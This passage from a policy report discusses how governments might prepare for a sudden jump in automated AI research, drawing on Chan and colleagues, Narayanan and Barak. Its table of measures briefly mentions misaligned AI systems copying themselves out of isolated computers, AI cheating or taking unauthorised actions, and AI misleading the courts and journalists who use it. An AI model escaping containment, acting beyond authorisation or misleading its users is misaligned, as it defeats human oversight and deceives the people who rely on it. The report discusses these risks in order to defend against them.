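The power to slow companies down is also open to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research at every company except its favourite. A rule meant to protect against misalignment would then help concentrate power. Delay would also postpone benefits such as new medicines. Clear legal limits and court review would reduce the risk of abuse but do little about the delayed benefits.

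Countries may also come into conflict over a jump. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share incident reports, run war games, and make clear whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research. War games and shared reports cost little. Threatening another country's data centres is riskier, because it could make a country that expects to fall behind more likely to strike early.

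To help society adapt, Chan and colleagues propose emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control. They also want governments to use AI to respond faster, with safeguards. A government could publish the rules its AI systems follow and require the systems to obey the law. Citizens and civil society groups would need their own AI to detect and challenge illegal uses.

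Someone who doubts there will be a jump could still support much of this. Narayanan, for example, thinks regulators should target closed loops of AI research that run without people, and company reports would help find them. He would probably have more reason to object to limits on who may develop strong AI.

### Measures that help in both phases

People who disagree about the risks of the two phases can still agree on work that would help in either phase. The table lists measures that Chan and colleagues or Barak support, though neither source sorts them by phase.

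| Measure | Use before a jump | Use after a jump | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated computers for risky tests | Keep agents from reaching outside systems | Make it harder for misaligned systems to copy themselves out | Slow down research |
| Independent inspectors in AI companies | Find careless practices and hidden incidents | Show whether people still oversee the research | Inspectors see trade secrets and may become too close to the company |
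| Alignment research | Reduces cheating and unauthorised actions | Makes AI researchers and AI monitors more trustworthy | Methods may fail on much stronger systems |
| Better defences against disease | Help against natural epidemics and ordinary terrorism | Give people a better chance against AI-designed viruses | Require factories, supplies and staff |
| Strong AI for courts, legislatures and journalists | Helps them check how governments use AI | Helps them keep up with a government that works at AI speed | The AI may mislead its users |
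| Sharing AI's economic gains widely | Supports workers who lose their jobs | Preserves incomes if little human work remains | Needs political agreement |

Besides reducing the risk of misalignment, alignment research helps courts and regulators, who can't rely on AI to monitor a government unless that AI is trustworthy. Better defences against disease would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a virus.

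Some of these measures would take much longer than others, and AI would not speed them all up equally. AI researchers may be able to write better monitoring software within days during a jump, but they won't be able to build a vaccine factory or train a corps of inspectors that quickly. Governments should therefore start with the measures that take longest and can leave more of the software to later AI.
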